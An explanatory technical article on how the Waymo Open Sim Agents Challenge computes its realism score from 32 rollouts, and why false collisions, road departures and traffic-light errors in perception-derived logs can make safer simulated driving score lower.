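# Why likelihood scores can reward unsafe behaviour when logged driving data contain errors

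## Traffic simulators and the driving logs they are compared with

A traffic simulator is a program that moves virtual cars, cyclists and pedestrians across a map of a road. Developers of self-driving cars use simulators to test new driving software before it is used on public streets. The software drives one virtual car, and the simulator controls the other road users, which researchers call simulation agents, or sim agents. A test is of little use if the sim agents behave oddly, so researchers grade them, usually by comparing the simulated traffic with traffic that a self-driving car recorded on a real road. The leading example is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public benchmark opened in 2023 by the self-driving company Waymo. Its score measures how likely the simulator is to produce the recorded traffic. However, some of the recordings contain collisions and road departures that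 never happened, and in those scenes a simulator can get a lower score for driving safely.

### Why a recording is not enough

Road tests are slow and expensive, and they are dangerous in the situations developers most want to examine. In simulation, a developer can run the same software through thousands of randomly varied encounters and count the failures.

The easiest source of traffic for such a test is a log, which holds the positions of all road users in a real scene, as a perception system reconstructed them from the recording car's sensors. In log replay, the new software takes over the car that made the recording, and every other road user repeats its recorded path. If the new software drives exactly as the old software did, no simulator can do better. *SimNet* (2021), an early paper on simulated traffic learned from data, describes replay as perfectly realistic but not reactive.

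Replayed cars become unrealistic when the tested car departs from what it did in the log. Suppose that in the log it drove straight through a junction with another car close behind, but the new software slows down for a pedestrian at the kerb. A real driver behind it would brake. The replayed car keeps its recorded speed and hits the tested car from behind. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the benchmark, calls the growing gap between the logged and the simulated car "pose divergence". It also notes that replayed agents make real drivers look far more aggressive than they are, because replayed agents never leave their recorded course.

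Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, measured the effect with four driving systems and 656 pairs of test runs. Each pair had one run with replayed traffic and one with cars that brake when something blocks their path. Under replay, 39 to 47% of runs ended in a collision, depending on the driving system. In 195 of the replay runs, the tested car was in a collision that was not its fault, and nearly all of these were rear-end collisions. With braking traffic, the number of such runs fell to 9, while the number of collisions that were the tested car's fault did not change significantly. Li and colleagues did not check whether their braking traffic resembles real driving, but the fall from 195 to 9 is hard to explain unless the replay caused most of those crashes.

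In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) collected 2,636 scenes in which the tested car turns, changes lane or adjusts its speed differently from the log. They chose scenes where the recorded traffic would get in the car's way. Replaying that traffic led to at least one collision with the tested car in 83% of the scenes. Because of how they picked the scenes, this figure doesn't estimate how often replay fails in ordinary testing, but it does show that replay is of little use once a real conflict arises.

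An older remedy is to make the other cars follow rules. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) describes the nuPlan benchmark for driving software, which offers both replayed traffic and cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and its distance to the car ahead. Its designers did not make pedestrians and cyclists reactive because their behaviour is hard to model. Montali and colleagues find that rule-following cars are too accommodating, which is the opposite error from that of replayed cars. Software that cuts in aggressively would pass a test against traffic that always makes room. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, a survey by Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), adds that such formulas capture aggregate traffic but represent the variety of individual drivers poorly.

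Developers want simulated agents that do what people would do, about as often as people would do it. Montali and colleagues accordingly define realism as a match with the full distribution of human behaviour, including bad driving. Nobody can write that distribution down, so their benchmark relies on a large collection of driving logs.

### The Waymo Open Motion Dataset

The logs come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, introduced in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021). It holds 103,354 segments of 20 seconds each, or 574 hours of driving in six American cities. Ettinger and colleagues searched a much larger body of recordings for events such as merges, lane changes, unprotected turns and close encounters, so the segments are not a random sample. They selected these events because most driving is straight and at a steady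 speed, and a model learns little from it. The recording car was sometimes driven by a person and sometimes by software, and according to Waymo's *Motion* page, the dataset's specification, the data have no label to tell the two apart.

For benchmarks, Waymo cuts the segments into overlapping 9.1-second scenes. Each scene has 91 steps, at ten steps a second: ten of history, one for the present and 80 of future. There are 486,995 scenes for training, 44,097 for validation and 44,920 for testing, and Waymo keeps the futures of the test scenes hidden.

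At each step, the log represents a road user as a three-dimensional box with a position, size, heading and velocity. A flag marks the steps at which the sensors had no valid measurement, for instance because a lorry blocked their view. The map is a separate layer of lines and polygons for lane centres, road edges, crosswalks and stop signs, together with the states of traffic lights. The specification has no field for collisions or for leaving the road, so a benchmark has to compute these events from geometry, by checking whether two boxes overlap or a box crosses a road-edge line. If a box or a line is slightly out of place, the log can appear to show an event that did not happen on the road.

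Software produced the boxes. Hand-labelling hundreds of hours of traffic would have cost too much, so Ettinger and colleagues used what they call an offboard perception system, which runs after the drive and not in the car. Because it doesn't have to work in real time, it can use larger models and look at later frames as well as earlier ones to locate an object. First, a detector proposes boxes in each sweep of the lidar, a laser scanner that measures the surroundings as a cloud of points. A tracker then links the boxes that seem to belong to the same object. Finally, a refinement network processes all the points gathered for that object and outputs a box for every frame. According to Waymo's *About* page, the box-generating model was trained on the company's Perception Dataset, a much smaller collection with labelled sensor data.

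The log is therefore an estimate of what happened, though by most accounts a good one. *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), which describes the system, found its boxes on par with human labels. Ettinger and colleagues repeated the comparison on five segments that additional people had labelled, and the software's distance errors were similar to those of the human labellers. A standard onboard detector did clearly worse. But five segments is a small sample, they came from the Perception Dataset, and the average error can be low even if a few boxes are badly wrong. If a car passes twenty centimetres from a kerb, one bad box can place it on the pavement in the log.

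Outsiders cannot check the motion data directly. Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, point out that Waymo's processing is proprietary and that the dataset comes without error figures. They compared the dataset with helicopter video of driverless taxis in Phoenix and found that it under-represents short gaps between vehicles and abrupt braking. The video dates from 2023 and the Waymo scenes from before 2021, so some of the difference may reflect real changes in how the cars drive. Some may also come from the offboard software, which smooths each track over time and can remove a sudden manoeuvre along with the noise. Zhang, Chung and colleagues also cite a finding that 71.7% of the traffic-light states in the raw data are unknown or missing.

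### The challenge task

An entrant in the Waymo challenge receives the map, the traffic lights and roughly one second of history, and has to simulate the next eight seconds. Each simulated continuation is called a rollout, and entrants must produce 32 per scene. A rollout covers every road user present at the start, up to 128 including the self-driving car. It simulates their joint future, so if a car gives way, the pedestrian in front of it can cross in the same rollout.

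The agents must also react to each other as the scene unfolds. Ten times a second the model has to look at where everyone now is before it chooses the next positions. The rules forbid planning all eight seconds at the outset and playing the plan back. They further require the model to split into two parts,

$$q(o_t \mid o_{<t}) = \pi(o_t^{\text{AV}} \mid o_{<t}) \; q(o_t^{\text{env}} \mid o_{<t}),$$

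where $\pi$ moves the self-driving car (AV), the second factor moves everyone else, and each sees only what has happened before step $t$, together with the map and the lights. Waymo's *Sim Agents* page, which sets out the current task, gives the reason: in principle a developer could then take out $\pi$ and put in a new release of the driving software.

In the challenge itself, nobody makes that swap, and the entrant controls both parts. Zhang and colleagues object in *ReactSim-Bench* that a model can then avoid collisions merely because it predicts its own car well. They tested SMART, the 2024 challenge winner, on their own scenes. When SMART controlled every road user, there were 0.0125 collisions with the self-driving car per scene. When the self-driving car followed a path supplied from outside the model, there were 0.1419, about eleven times as many.

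Two simplifications affect the quality of the comparison. No new road users enter a simulated scene, and each box keeps the size it had at the last step of history. In the log, box sizes change even for cars, whose real size is fixed, which shows that the log is an estimate.

Montali and colleagues write $s_t$ for the true state of the world, which nobody can observe, and $o_t$ for the perception system's representation of it. They treat the perception system as fixed and ask entrants to model $o_t$. On a strict reading, a simulator that reproduces a perception error meets this requirement, but a developer who wants to know whether a car will be safe in real traffic cares about $s_t$.

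Each scene has only one recorded future, so Waymo estimates a probability distribution from the 32 rollouts and calculates how probable the logged future is under it. It does this separately for features such as speed, distance to other objects, collisions and road departures, then takes a weighted average of the results to get the realism score (officially the "realism meta-metric"). Waymo is holding no formal competition in 2026, but the leaderboards remain open, according to its *Challenges* page.

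### Two ways to train a sim agent

Most sim agents begin with imitation training. The model is given a moment from a log and predicts what each road user did next, and training adjusts it to make the recorded move more probable. Many recent models predict motion much as a language model predicts the next word. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Modules Generalize?*, for example, cut each path into half-second pieces and describe the motion with a vocabulary of 169 changes in speed and direction. A known weakness of imitation is that small mistakes add up over eight seconds and carry the agent into situations that the logs never covered. Imitation also gives the model no way to distinguish a real swerve from an apparent one caused by a faulty bounding box, because the log records both as driver behaviour.

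Reinforcement learning fine-tuning starts from an imitation model. The model produces rollouts, a reward function scores them, for instance by penalising each collision or road departure, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more probable. The simplest method, REINFORCE, uses the reward directly. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) compares several rollouts with one another and adds a penalty for moving too far from the imitation model, which keeps the driving human-like. The reward need not measure safety. *RLFTSim* (2026) builds its reward from the challenge's realism score, and *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) places a round of metric-oriented reinforcement learning between two rounds of supervised training.

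### A kerb that nobody crossed

Suppose a car drives close to a kerb without touching it, but the perception software places the car's bounding box slightly too far to the right, so the log shows the car crossing the kerb. Two models then simulate the scene. The first was trained only by imitation, and its simulated car clips the kerb in a few of its 32 rollouts. The second was then trained further to stay on the road, and its simulated car does so in all 32. The score depends on how probable each model made the logged event, which here is a road departure. The first model gave it some probability and the second almost none, so the second scores lower even though its simulated car stayed on the road, as the real car did.

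Wang and colleagues found a scene in the Waymo data where noise in the observations had pushed the logged car into the road boundary. After a manual review, they estimated that such scenes make up about 6% of the validation set. Their imitation-trained model had an off-road rate (the share of simulated agents that leave the road) of 6.7% in this scene, and fine-tuning with GRPO cut it to 0.5%. The road-departure part of the score, where higher is better, nevertheless fell from 0.771 to 0.176, and the scene's realism score fell from 0.700 to 0.550. *SPACeR* (2025), a paper on agents that learn by driving among copies of themselves, describes how agents receive a higher likelihood for repeating logged collisions and road departures that sensor noise produced.

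## How the realism score is computed from 32 rollouts

In the kerb example, the two models gave the logged road departure different probabilities. But entrants in the Waymo challenge upload only positions and headings, so Waymo has to estimate such probabilities from the 32 rollouts.

Montali and colleagues start from the score they would use if every model could report its own probabilities. This is the average negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the logged futures,

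$$\mathrm{NLL}^{*} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{i=1}^{|\mathcal{D}|}\log q(o_{\geq 1,i}\mid o_{<1,i}),$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of scenes, $o_{<1,i}$ is the history of scene $i$, $o_{\geq 1,i}$ is its logged future and $q$ is the model's distribution over futures. The more probable a model makes the logged futures, the lower its NLL.

Waymo scores separate features of a future instead of the whole future for two reasons. First, a future with 128 road users, 80 steps and four numbers per position (three coordinates and a heading) consists of 40,960 numbers, and 32 samples are far too few to estimate a distribution over so many. Second, many models can generate a future but cannot calculate how probable it was.

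### The ten features

Waymo uses ten features in the 2025 version of the score, which is the current one.

| Group | Feature | Value for one road user |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | Linear speed | Distance moved per step |
| Motion | Linear acceleration | Change in linear speed |
| Motion | Angular speed | Change in heading per step |
| Motion | Angular acceleration | Change in angular speed |
| Interaction | Distance to nearest object | Metres; negative if the two shapes overlap |
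| Interaction | Time to collision | Seconds until a vehicle would hit the object it is following, at constant speeds |
| Interaction | Collision | Yes or no |
| Map | Distance to road edge | Metres; negative on the road, positive off it |
| Map | Road departure | Yes or no |
| Map | Traffic light violation | Yes or no; vehicles only |

Waymo computes all ten in the same way for the log and for the rollouts.

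Waymo scores only the self-driving car and up to eight other road users that the dataset marks as prediction targets, according to Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues in *Supplementary Material for RLFTSim*. The model still has to simulate everyone else, and they affect the score indirectly, for example when a scored car runs into one of them. Waymo also removes from the log any road user who appears after the simulation starts, because no entrant could have known about them.

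### From rollouts to a probability

Seven of the ten features are measurements. Take the linear speed of one car. Thirty-two rollouts of 80 steps give 2,560 simulated speeds, which Waymo sorts into bins (20 of them, in Ahmadi and colleagues' account). The share of speeds in a bin is the estimated probability of that bin. For road user $a$ and bin $k$,

$$\hat{P}_{a}(k) = \frac{1}{32\cdot 80}\sum_{i=1}^{32}\sum_{t=1}^{80}\mathbb{1}\{f^{(i)}_{a,t}\in \text{bin } k\},$$

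where $f^{(i)}_{a,t}$ is the feature's value in rollout $i$ at step $t$, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Each road user has its own histogram, as Waymo's *Scenario Generation* page confirms, so the speeds of a car never mix with those of a pedestrian.

Montali and colleagues deliberately pooled all 80 steps into one histogram. With a separate histogram for each step, a simulated driver would get credit for braking only if it braked at the same moment as the logged driver. With the pooled histogram, braking a second later doesn't lower the score on this feature, but the score also ignores the order of events.

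Next comes the log. At each step, the logged speed falls into some bin $k^{*}_t$, and the histogram gives that bin's probability. Writing $\mathrm{NLL}_t = -\log \hat{P}_a(k^{*}_t)$, Montali and colleagues average over the steps at which the log has a valid measurement ($v_t$) and then exponentiate:

$$m = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{\sum_t \mathbb{1}\{v_t\}}\sum_t \mathbb{1}\{v_t\}\,\mathrm{NLL}_t\right).$$

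The result is a geometric mean of the probabilities, so it lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the logged car spends half its steps in one speed bin and half in the next. If the model's rollouts put 60% of their speeds in the first bin and 30% in the second, the car's score for linear speed is $\sqrt{0.6\times 0.3}$, or about 0.42.

A geometric mean is zero if any of its values is zero. If the logged car reaches a speed that never occurs in the rollouts, the raw histogram gives that speed a probability of zero, and its logarithm is undefined. Waymo prevents this by adding a smoothing constant to the count in every bin. Montali and colleagues give its value as 0.1. An otherwise empty bin then has a probability of about 0.00004, so the score still falls heavily if the logged speed is often in that bin.

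Varied rollouts score higher partly because 32 identical ones fill few bins, which makes the log more likely to land in an empty bin. Montali and colleagues found that a motion-prediction model scored 11% higher with 32 different rollouts than with its most probable rollout repeated 32 times.

The bins also have hard edges, so two almost equal distances to the nearest object can get quite different probabilities if an edge lies between them. Cornelisse plots the likelihood for this distance in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, an essay on the score's limitations, and finds sudden jumps.

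### Collisions and road departures

For collisions, Waymo checks whether the road user touched anything at any point in each rollout. This gives 32 yes-or-no values, one per rollout, instead of 2,560 separate values. The log gives one yes-or-no value. Waymo treats road departures the same way.

Suppose the event occurs in $c$ of the 32 rollouts. The histogram now has two bins, "yes" with a count of $c$ and "no" with a count of $32-c$. Adding the smoothing constant $a$ to each bin brings the total to $32+2a$, so

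$$\hat{P}(\text{yes}) = \frac{c+a}{32+2a}, \qquad \hat{P}(\text{no}) = \frac{32-c+a}{32+2a}.$$

If the log contains the event, the road user's likelihood is the first expression. Otherwise it is the second.

The value of $a$ is less certain than the formula. Montali and colleagues mention only the 0.1 they use for histograms. The research group Emerge Lab has rewritten the score for its own driving simulator, PufferDrive, and its code uses 0.001 for yes/no features. The choice hardly matters unless the rollouts are unanimous:

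| Rollouts with the logged outcome | Probability if $a=0.001$ | Probability if $a=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 32 | 0.00003 | 0.003 |
| 1 of 32 | 0.031 | 0.034 |
| 4 of 32 | 0.125 | 0.127 |
| 16 of 32 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 32 of 32 | 0.99997 | 0.997 |

The last row can be used to check Waymo's value of $a$ without its code. Montali and colleagues report a score of 1.000 on both collisions and road departures for the logged oracle, a reference entry that copies the log 32 times. Since every rollout agrees with the log, the likelihood is $(32+a)/(32+2a)$. With $a=0.1$ that would be 0.997, and it rounds to 1.000 only if $a$ is below about 0.016. This rules out 0.1 for these two features, but it doesn't prove that Waymo uses 0.001.

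Each rollout records only whether a road user collides, so the score ignores how often or how badly it does. Cornelisse demonstrated this with Emerge Lab's version of the score, starting from 32 copies of the log in scenes without logged collisions. Cornelisse marked one rollout as a collision at more and more steps, and collisions after the first did not change the score. By the formula, the collision likelihood stays at 0.97 because 31 of the 32 rollouts still agree with the log. When Cornelisse instead marked a single collision in each of the 32 rollouts, the overall score fell from 0.82 to 0.57.

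### Averaging over road users

A scene usually has several scored road users, and Waymo must combine their likelihoods into one number per feature. It could average the log-likelihoods and then exponentiate, or exponentiate each one and then average. Suppose a scene has five scored road users. For four of them, all 32 rollouts match the log on collisions, and for the fifth, none do. With $a=0.001$, exponentiating first gives about 0.80, the average of four values near 1 and one near 0. Averaging the logarithms first gives 0.13.

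Published accounts conflict on which of these Waymo does. The formula in Montali and colleagues gives the average over time but not the average over road users. Ahmadi and colleagues pool the logarithms over all scored road users and valid steps, then exponentiate. Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *ECoSim*, exponentiate for each road user and then average. In the notes to a correction of Emerge Lab's version, Cornelisse (2026) also says that Waymo exponentiates first, but an automated summary on the same page describes the opposite change.

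Waymo's metric code would settle the matter, but even without it, published scores provide a fairly strong test. *SceneDiffuser* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Waymo, lists both likelihood scores and plain collision rates for several entries. One is a constant-velocity agent, which makes every road user keep its last speed and heading. Its 32 rollouts are identical, so each road user's collision likelihood is either almost 1 or almost 0. If Waymo exponentiated first, the overall collision likelihood would be roughly the share of road users whose simulated outcome matches the log. In simulation 31.4% of road users collide, and in the log 2.8% do. Even if no road user collided in both, 65.8% would match, giving a likelihood of about 0.66. The reported figure is 0.355, so Waymo probably does not exponentiate first.

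That test assumes that the collision rates cover the same road users as the likelihoods. A test using a second entry, the random agent, depends less on this assumption. The agent places all road users almost on top of one another beside the self-driving car's starting point, so they all collide in every rollout. If Waymo exponentiated first, the agent would score nearly 1 for each scored road user who collides in the log. With a logged collision rate of 2.8%, its overall score would be about 0.028, but Jiang and colleagues report 0.000.

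Both results fit the formula in Ahmadi and colleagues, in which the logarithms come together before the exponential. For feature $j$ in scene $i$,

$$m_{i,j} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{(a,t)\in V}\log \hat{P}_{j,a}(k^{*}_{j,a,t})\right),$$

where $V$ contains every valid step of every scored road user. For collisions and road departures, which have no time steps, it contains one entry per road user. If this is how Waymo calculates the score, one road user with a near-zero probability can pull down the likelihood of the whole scene.

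### Weighting the features

The last step is a weighted average over features, followed by a plain average over scenes:

$$\mathcal{M} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j} w_j\, m_{i,j}, \qquad \sum_j w_j = 1.$$

Here $N$ is the number of scenes and $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$. Montali and colleagues print an additional division by the number of features, but their published scores fit the formula without it. The feature scores are no longer logarithms at this point, so a complete failure on one feature lowers a scene's score by at most that feature's weight, however small the underlying probability.

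Waymo's page refers readers to a configuration file for the weights. Cornelisse reports 0.25 each for collisions and road departures, and the collision weight matches the drop of 0.25, from 0.82 to 0.57, in the experiment with added collisions. That experiment used Emerge Lab's version, but Waymo's own 2024 scores, reported in Jiang and colleagues, are also consistent with weights of 0.25 for each of these two features, 0.05 for each of the four motion features and 0.10 for each of the remaining three.

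For the 2025 version, which added traffic lights, Ahmadi and colleagues report one score per group. Total weights of 0.20 for motion, 0.45 for interaction and 0.35 for map, the same as in 2024, reproduce their overall scores. If collisions and road departures kept their weights of 0.25 each, that leaves 0.20 for the other two interaction features and 0.10 for the other two map features. Cornelisse gives traffic lights a weight of 0.05, so distance to the road edge must have the other 0.05. The split of the 0.20 between distance to the nearest object and time to collision is less certain, though an equal split would match 2024.

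On these figures, two yes/no measures per road user make up half of the realism score, while speed and acceleration, which provide the detail in most of a rollout's 40,960 numbers, make up a fifth.

### The logged oracle

No entrant could submit the logged oracle, because Waymo keeps the test futures hidden. Montali and colleagues use it as a practical upper limit. In their 2023 results, which had nine features and gave collisions and road departures only twice the weight of the others, it scored as follows:

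| Feature | Likelihood of the logged oracle, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Linear speed | 0.561 |
| Linear acceleration | 0.330 |
| Angular speed | 0.563 |
| Angular acceleration | 0.489 |
| Distance to nearest object | 0.485 |
| Collision | 1.000 |
| Time to collision | 0.881 |
| Distance to road edge | 0.713 |
| Road departure | 1.000 |
| **Overall** | **0.722** |

The yes/no formula gives full marks when every rollout agrees with the log. The logged oracle always meets this condition on the collision and off-road features because its 32 rollouts are copies of the log. If the log shows a collision, all 32 copies show it too, even if the collision is a data error and never happened. In the 2024 results of Jiang and colleagues, the logged oracle scores 1.000 on both features despite a collision rate of 2.8% and an off-road rate of 11.1%.

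The other features score below the maximum because their values are pooled over time. For the car that spends half of its logged steps in one speed bin and half in the next, a perfect copy puts 50% of its simulated speeds in each bin. The logged speed therefore has a probability of 0.5 at every step, and the car scores 0.5 for linear speed even though its rollouts match the log exactly.

In general, let $\alpha_k$ be the share of a road user's logged steps that fall in bin $k$. Leaving out the smoothing constant, a model with histogram $\hat{P}$ scores

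$$m = \prod_k \hat{P}(k)^{\alpha_k} \;\leq\; \prod_k \alpha_k^{\alpha_k} = e^{-H(\alpha)},$$

where $H(\alpha)=-\sum_k \alpha_k\log\alpha_k$ is the entropy of the logged values, a measure of how widely they spread over the bins. Equality holds when $\hat{P}(k)=\alpha_k$, so no histogram does better than the copy's. For a parked car, whose speed stays in one bin, the limit is 1. For a car that speeds up and slows down it is much lower. The highest possible score therefore depends on how varied the recorded driving is, and it changes from one set of scenes to another.

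Emerge Lab's notes on its version of the score confirm the explanation. When the lab used a separate histogram for each time step, the copied log's motion scores rose to 1, apart from the effect of the smoothing constant.

The overall figure of 0.722 is out of date. Jiang and colleagues report 0.819 under the 2024 scoring, and Ahmadi and colleagues report 0.829 under the 2025 scoring. Most of the rise comes from the change in weights. Applying the 2024 weights to the 2023 results in the table gives 0.805, because they give more weight to the two features on which a copy is perfect.

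Errors in the log do not noticeably lower this limit. In *Waymo Open Sim Agent Challenge (WOSAC) benchmark*, Emerge Lab's documentation of its version of the benchmark, the copied log scores 0.832 on 229 scenes selected to contain no logged collisions or road departures. It scores 0.833 on a validation set of 10,000 scenes.

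## How false collisions and road departures enter the log

Waymo computes collisions and road departures from geometry, so a false one can come from an error in a bounding box, a track, the map or a traffic light, or from the way a benchmark tests for overlap.

### Boxes larger than the vehicle

A lidar on a moving car detects only the sides of other vehicles that face it, so the perception software has to estimate where the far side is to get the vehicle's length and width. Offboard processing helps because a car visible only from the rear in one frame may be visible from the side in another, but some vehicles are never visible enough for a good estimate.

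Even an accurate box is slightly larger than the vehicle. The box is rectangular from above, but most cars have rounded corners, so two boxes can overlap at the corners while the cars are still apart. Some collision checks use a capsule instead, because its rounded ends fit the car more closely. The excess matters most where vehicles are close together. If two cars are parked 30 cm apart and each box extends 20 cm too far into the gap, the boxes overlap and the log will contain a false collision.

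Ettinger and colleagues found that software closely matched human labellers, but a dataset with human-level boxes can still contain many false collisions, because people also disagree about where a box should end.

### Jitter and occlusion

Tracking error also shifts a vehicle's box slightly from step to step. A single overlapping step is enough to record a collision, so small risks at each step add up. If a car passing close to another had a 0.1% chance of a false overlap at each step, and the steps were independent, its chance over 80 steps would be $1-0.999^{80}$, or 7.7%. The true figure would be lower because neighbouring steps share much of their error, especially after smoothing.

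Occlusion causes larger faults. Just before and after a lorry hides a car, the software may have only a few laser points from one corner of the car. The tracker can also fail to recognise a car that reappears, or assign two overlapping tracks to one vehicle. Ettinger and colleagues describe such faults as typical of onboard systems.

Some gross errors remain even after offboard processing. Ivanovic, Song and colleagues (2023), whose software package *trajdata* converts eight datasets of vehicle and pedestrian movement to one format, found speeds above 60 metres per second (216 km/h) in the Waymo data, and not only for cars, though no pedestrian can move that fast. Such failures are probably rare among clearly visible cars. Before comparing the Waymo data with helicopter video, Zhang, Chung and colleagues discarded every car-following episode with an acceleration above 10 m/s² or a gap between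 cars that jumped by more than 30 metres within a tenth of a second. This removed fewer than 1% of episodes.

Tracks are worse for road users that the dataset does not mark as prediction targets. Wang and colleagues left these road users out of the main part of their model's training because their tracks contain a lot of noise and many missing values. A scored car can still collide with one of them, so an error in the other road user's box can produce a false collision even when the scored car is tracked well.

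### Box sizes fixed at the last step of history

When Waymo computes the score, it appears to fix box sizes in the log as well as in rollouts. If it tested the log with changing boxes and the logged oracle's 32 copies with fixed ones, their collision results would sometimes differ. The oracle would then score below the 1.000 that Montali and colleagues report.

One bad size estimate can then last for the whole simulation. If the software overestimates a car's width by 30 cm at the last step of history and corrects the error a tenth of a second later, the car's box still extends 15 cm too far on each side for the next eight seconds, in the log and in every rollout. A box that becomes too wide only later in the recording does not affect the score. A researcher who counts collisions using the recorded boxes, whose sizes change over time, may therefore get a somewhat different list from the one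 that affects the score.

### Coarse collision grids

Some false collisions in nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 scenes recorded mainly in Boston and Singapore, come from the collision test rather than the bounding boxes. Researchers who use nuScenes to evaluate driving software commonly draw all vehicles and pedestrians onto a grid seen from above and check whether the car's path enters an occupied cell. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng et al., 2023) applied this test to the path the recording car took. With 0.5-metre cells, about 2% of the samples showed a collision, although the car had hit nothing, because two objects less than half a metre apart can fall into the same cell.

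With 0.6-metre cells, the collision rate in the validation set rose from 2.0% to 3.0%, and in the training set it was 4.8%. In one example from Zhai and colleagues, the collision disappears with 0.1-metre cells. The effect is large compared with the differences researchers want to measure. Two planners in their comparison had average collision rates of 0.19% and 0.14%, a difference of two or three samples out of 4,819. A rate of 2% is about 96 samples.

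Waymo's score doesn't have this fault, because it measures the distance between shapes directly. But the nuScenes result shows how many ordinary encounters come within half a metre of a collision, close enough that a modest box error can also produce a false collision.

### Car parks and driveways missing from the map

Whether a vehicle counts as having left the road depends on the map as well as the vehicle's bounding box. Waymo draws road edges as lines with points half a metre apart, which adds little error. On a kerb with a turning radius of six metres, a straight segment of that length deviates from the true curve by about 5 mm.

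Areas missing from the map matter much more. Ettinger and colleagues' list of map features does not include car parks or driveways. Later releases improved the maps, but Wang and colleagues still found incomplete labelling, which makes a vehicle entering a parking area appear to hit the edge of the road. This can happen even when the vehicle's box is accurate to the centimetre, because the vehicle did cross the mapped edge, which should have had a gap there.

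Other datasets have the same problem. Ivanovic and colleagues found that the nuScenes map poorly covers areas away from the main roads, where the dataset contains many parked cars. They left Waymo out of their off-road comparison because its maps often don't link lane centres to lane boundaries, which makes a lane's area hard to reconstruct.

Their test was also more lenient than Waymo's, which counts a vehicle as off the road when one corner crosses the boundary. They counted it only when its centre crossed, so a car two metres wide had to be a metre over the line.

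### Missing and wrong traffic lights

The realism score has used traffic light data since 2025. These data are poor because a camera on the recording car mainly sees the lights for its own approach, and image recognition misreads some of those. *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71.7% of light states are unknown or missing. The study covers more than 360,000 scenes with traffic lights, about two thirds of the training and validation data.

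A missing traffic-light state can hide a real red-light crossing but cannot produce a false one, because the log then has no red light to cross. A wrong state is worse because it can produce a false crossing. In one scene, several cars cross the stop line at speed while the log shows a red light, so the light was almost certainly green. In the original data, at least one vehicle crosses on red in 15.7% of the scenes with traffic lights.

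Yan and colleagues repaired the traffic-light states using the movement of cars. Cars that pull away or cross the stop line at speed suggest a green light, and cars that brake suggest a red one. The method then picks the closest light combination possible at a standard American junction (ten for a four-way junction) and removes phases too short to be real. After the repair, 2.9% of scenes contained a red-light crossing, even though the count now included previously missing lights.

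Some of the removed crossings may have been real violations, because the method relabels a light as green when cars drive through it. Yan and colleagues tested it on a simulated junction where they knew the true states, and it recovered 96 to 98% of them. However, they had tuned it on the same junction, so it may be less accurate on real ones. Still, it is hard to believe that somebody ran a red light in nearly one in six nine-second recordings.

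### How often these events appear

Cornelisse drew 5,000 scenes at random from the Waymo training set and found a collision in 4.2% of the recorded trajectories and an off-road event in 16.3%. The count covers only prediction targets, and Cornelisse expects that including other road users would add more false events.

Jiang and colleagues report lower rates for the logged oracle, with collisions at 2.8% and road departures at 11.1%. The gap may come from different scenes or different rules for detecting events. In both counts, road departures are about four times as common as collisions.

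These percentages have different units from the estimate by Wang and colleagues, which counts scenes:

| Source | Unit | Event | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cornelisse | Trajectories, Waymo training set | Collision | 4.2% |
| Cornelisse | Trajectories, Waymo training set | Road departure | 16.3% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Road users in the Waymo log | Collision | 2.8% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Road users in the Waymo log | Road departure | 11.1% |
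| Wang and colleagues | Scenes, Waymo validation set | False event, judged by hand | About 6% |
| Yan and colleagues | Waymo scenes with traffic lights | At least one red-light crossing | 15.7% |
| Zhai and colleagues | Paths of the recording car, nuScenes validation set | Overlap on a 0.5 m grid | About 2% |

Only Wang et al. and Zhai et al. report error rates. The other rows include all apparent events, whether or not they happened.

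The 16.3% and the 6% cannot be estimates of the same thing. Wang and colleagues say that a scene has at least two prediction targets. If road departures occurred independently across trajectories, a rate of 16.3% would put at least one in about 30% of two-target scenes. If both targets always left the road together, the share would be 16.3%, which is still well above 6%. The two samples come from different parts of the dataset, but that is unlikely to explain such a gap. Wang and colleagues probably did not regard most logged road departures as errors of the kind they were looking for.

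### Comparison with other recordings

Ivanovic and colleagues ran the same consistency checks on several datasets to see whether Waymo's data are unusually bad. They had no ground truth to compare the data with, so they counted events that should almost never occur, such as overlapping boxes. In most datasets, fewer than 5% of vehicles had a collision. Waymo's automatic boxes did nearly as well as the human-made boxes in nuScenes, which suggests that redrawing them by hand would not remove the problem.

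Filming from above would help more, because the camera captures the full outline of every vehicle. INTERACTION, a dataset filmed largely by drones, had vehicle collision rates lower by orders of magnitude. Overhead filming is not enough on its own, though. The Stanford Drone Dataset was also filmed from above, but its bounding boxes cannot rotate, so a car standing diagonally gets a box more than twice its real area.

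Zhang, Chung and colleagues also used a view from above, but they examined how vehicles move rather than whether they collide. They measured the time gaps between cars as a queue sets off at a green light. The average gap for the second car was 2.89 seconds in the Waymo data and 2.31 seconds in an earlier traffic-camera study, and the Waymo average was longer at every position in the queue. The researchers also compared 38 episodes of braking to a stop and 13 lane changes from Phoenix with Waymo episodes. Both sets differed from the Waymo episodes more than the Waymo episodes differed from each other, even after the researchers corrected for measurement error in the video.

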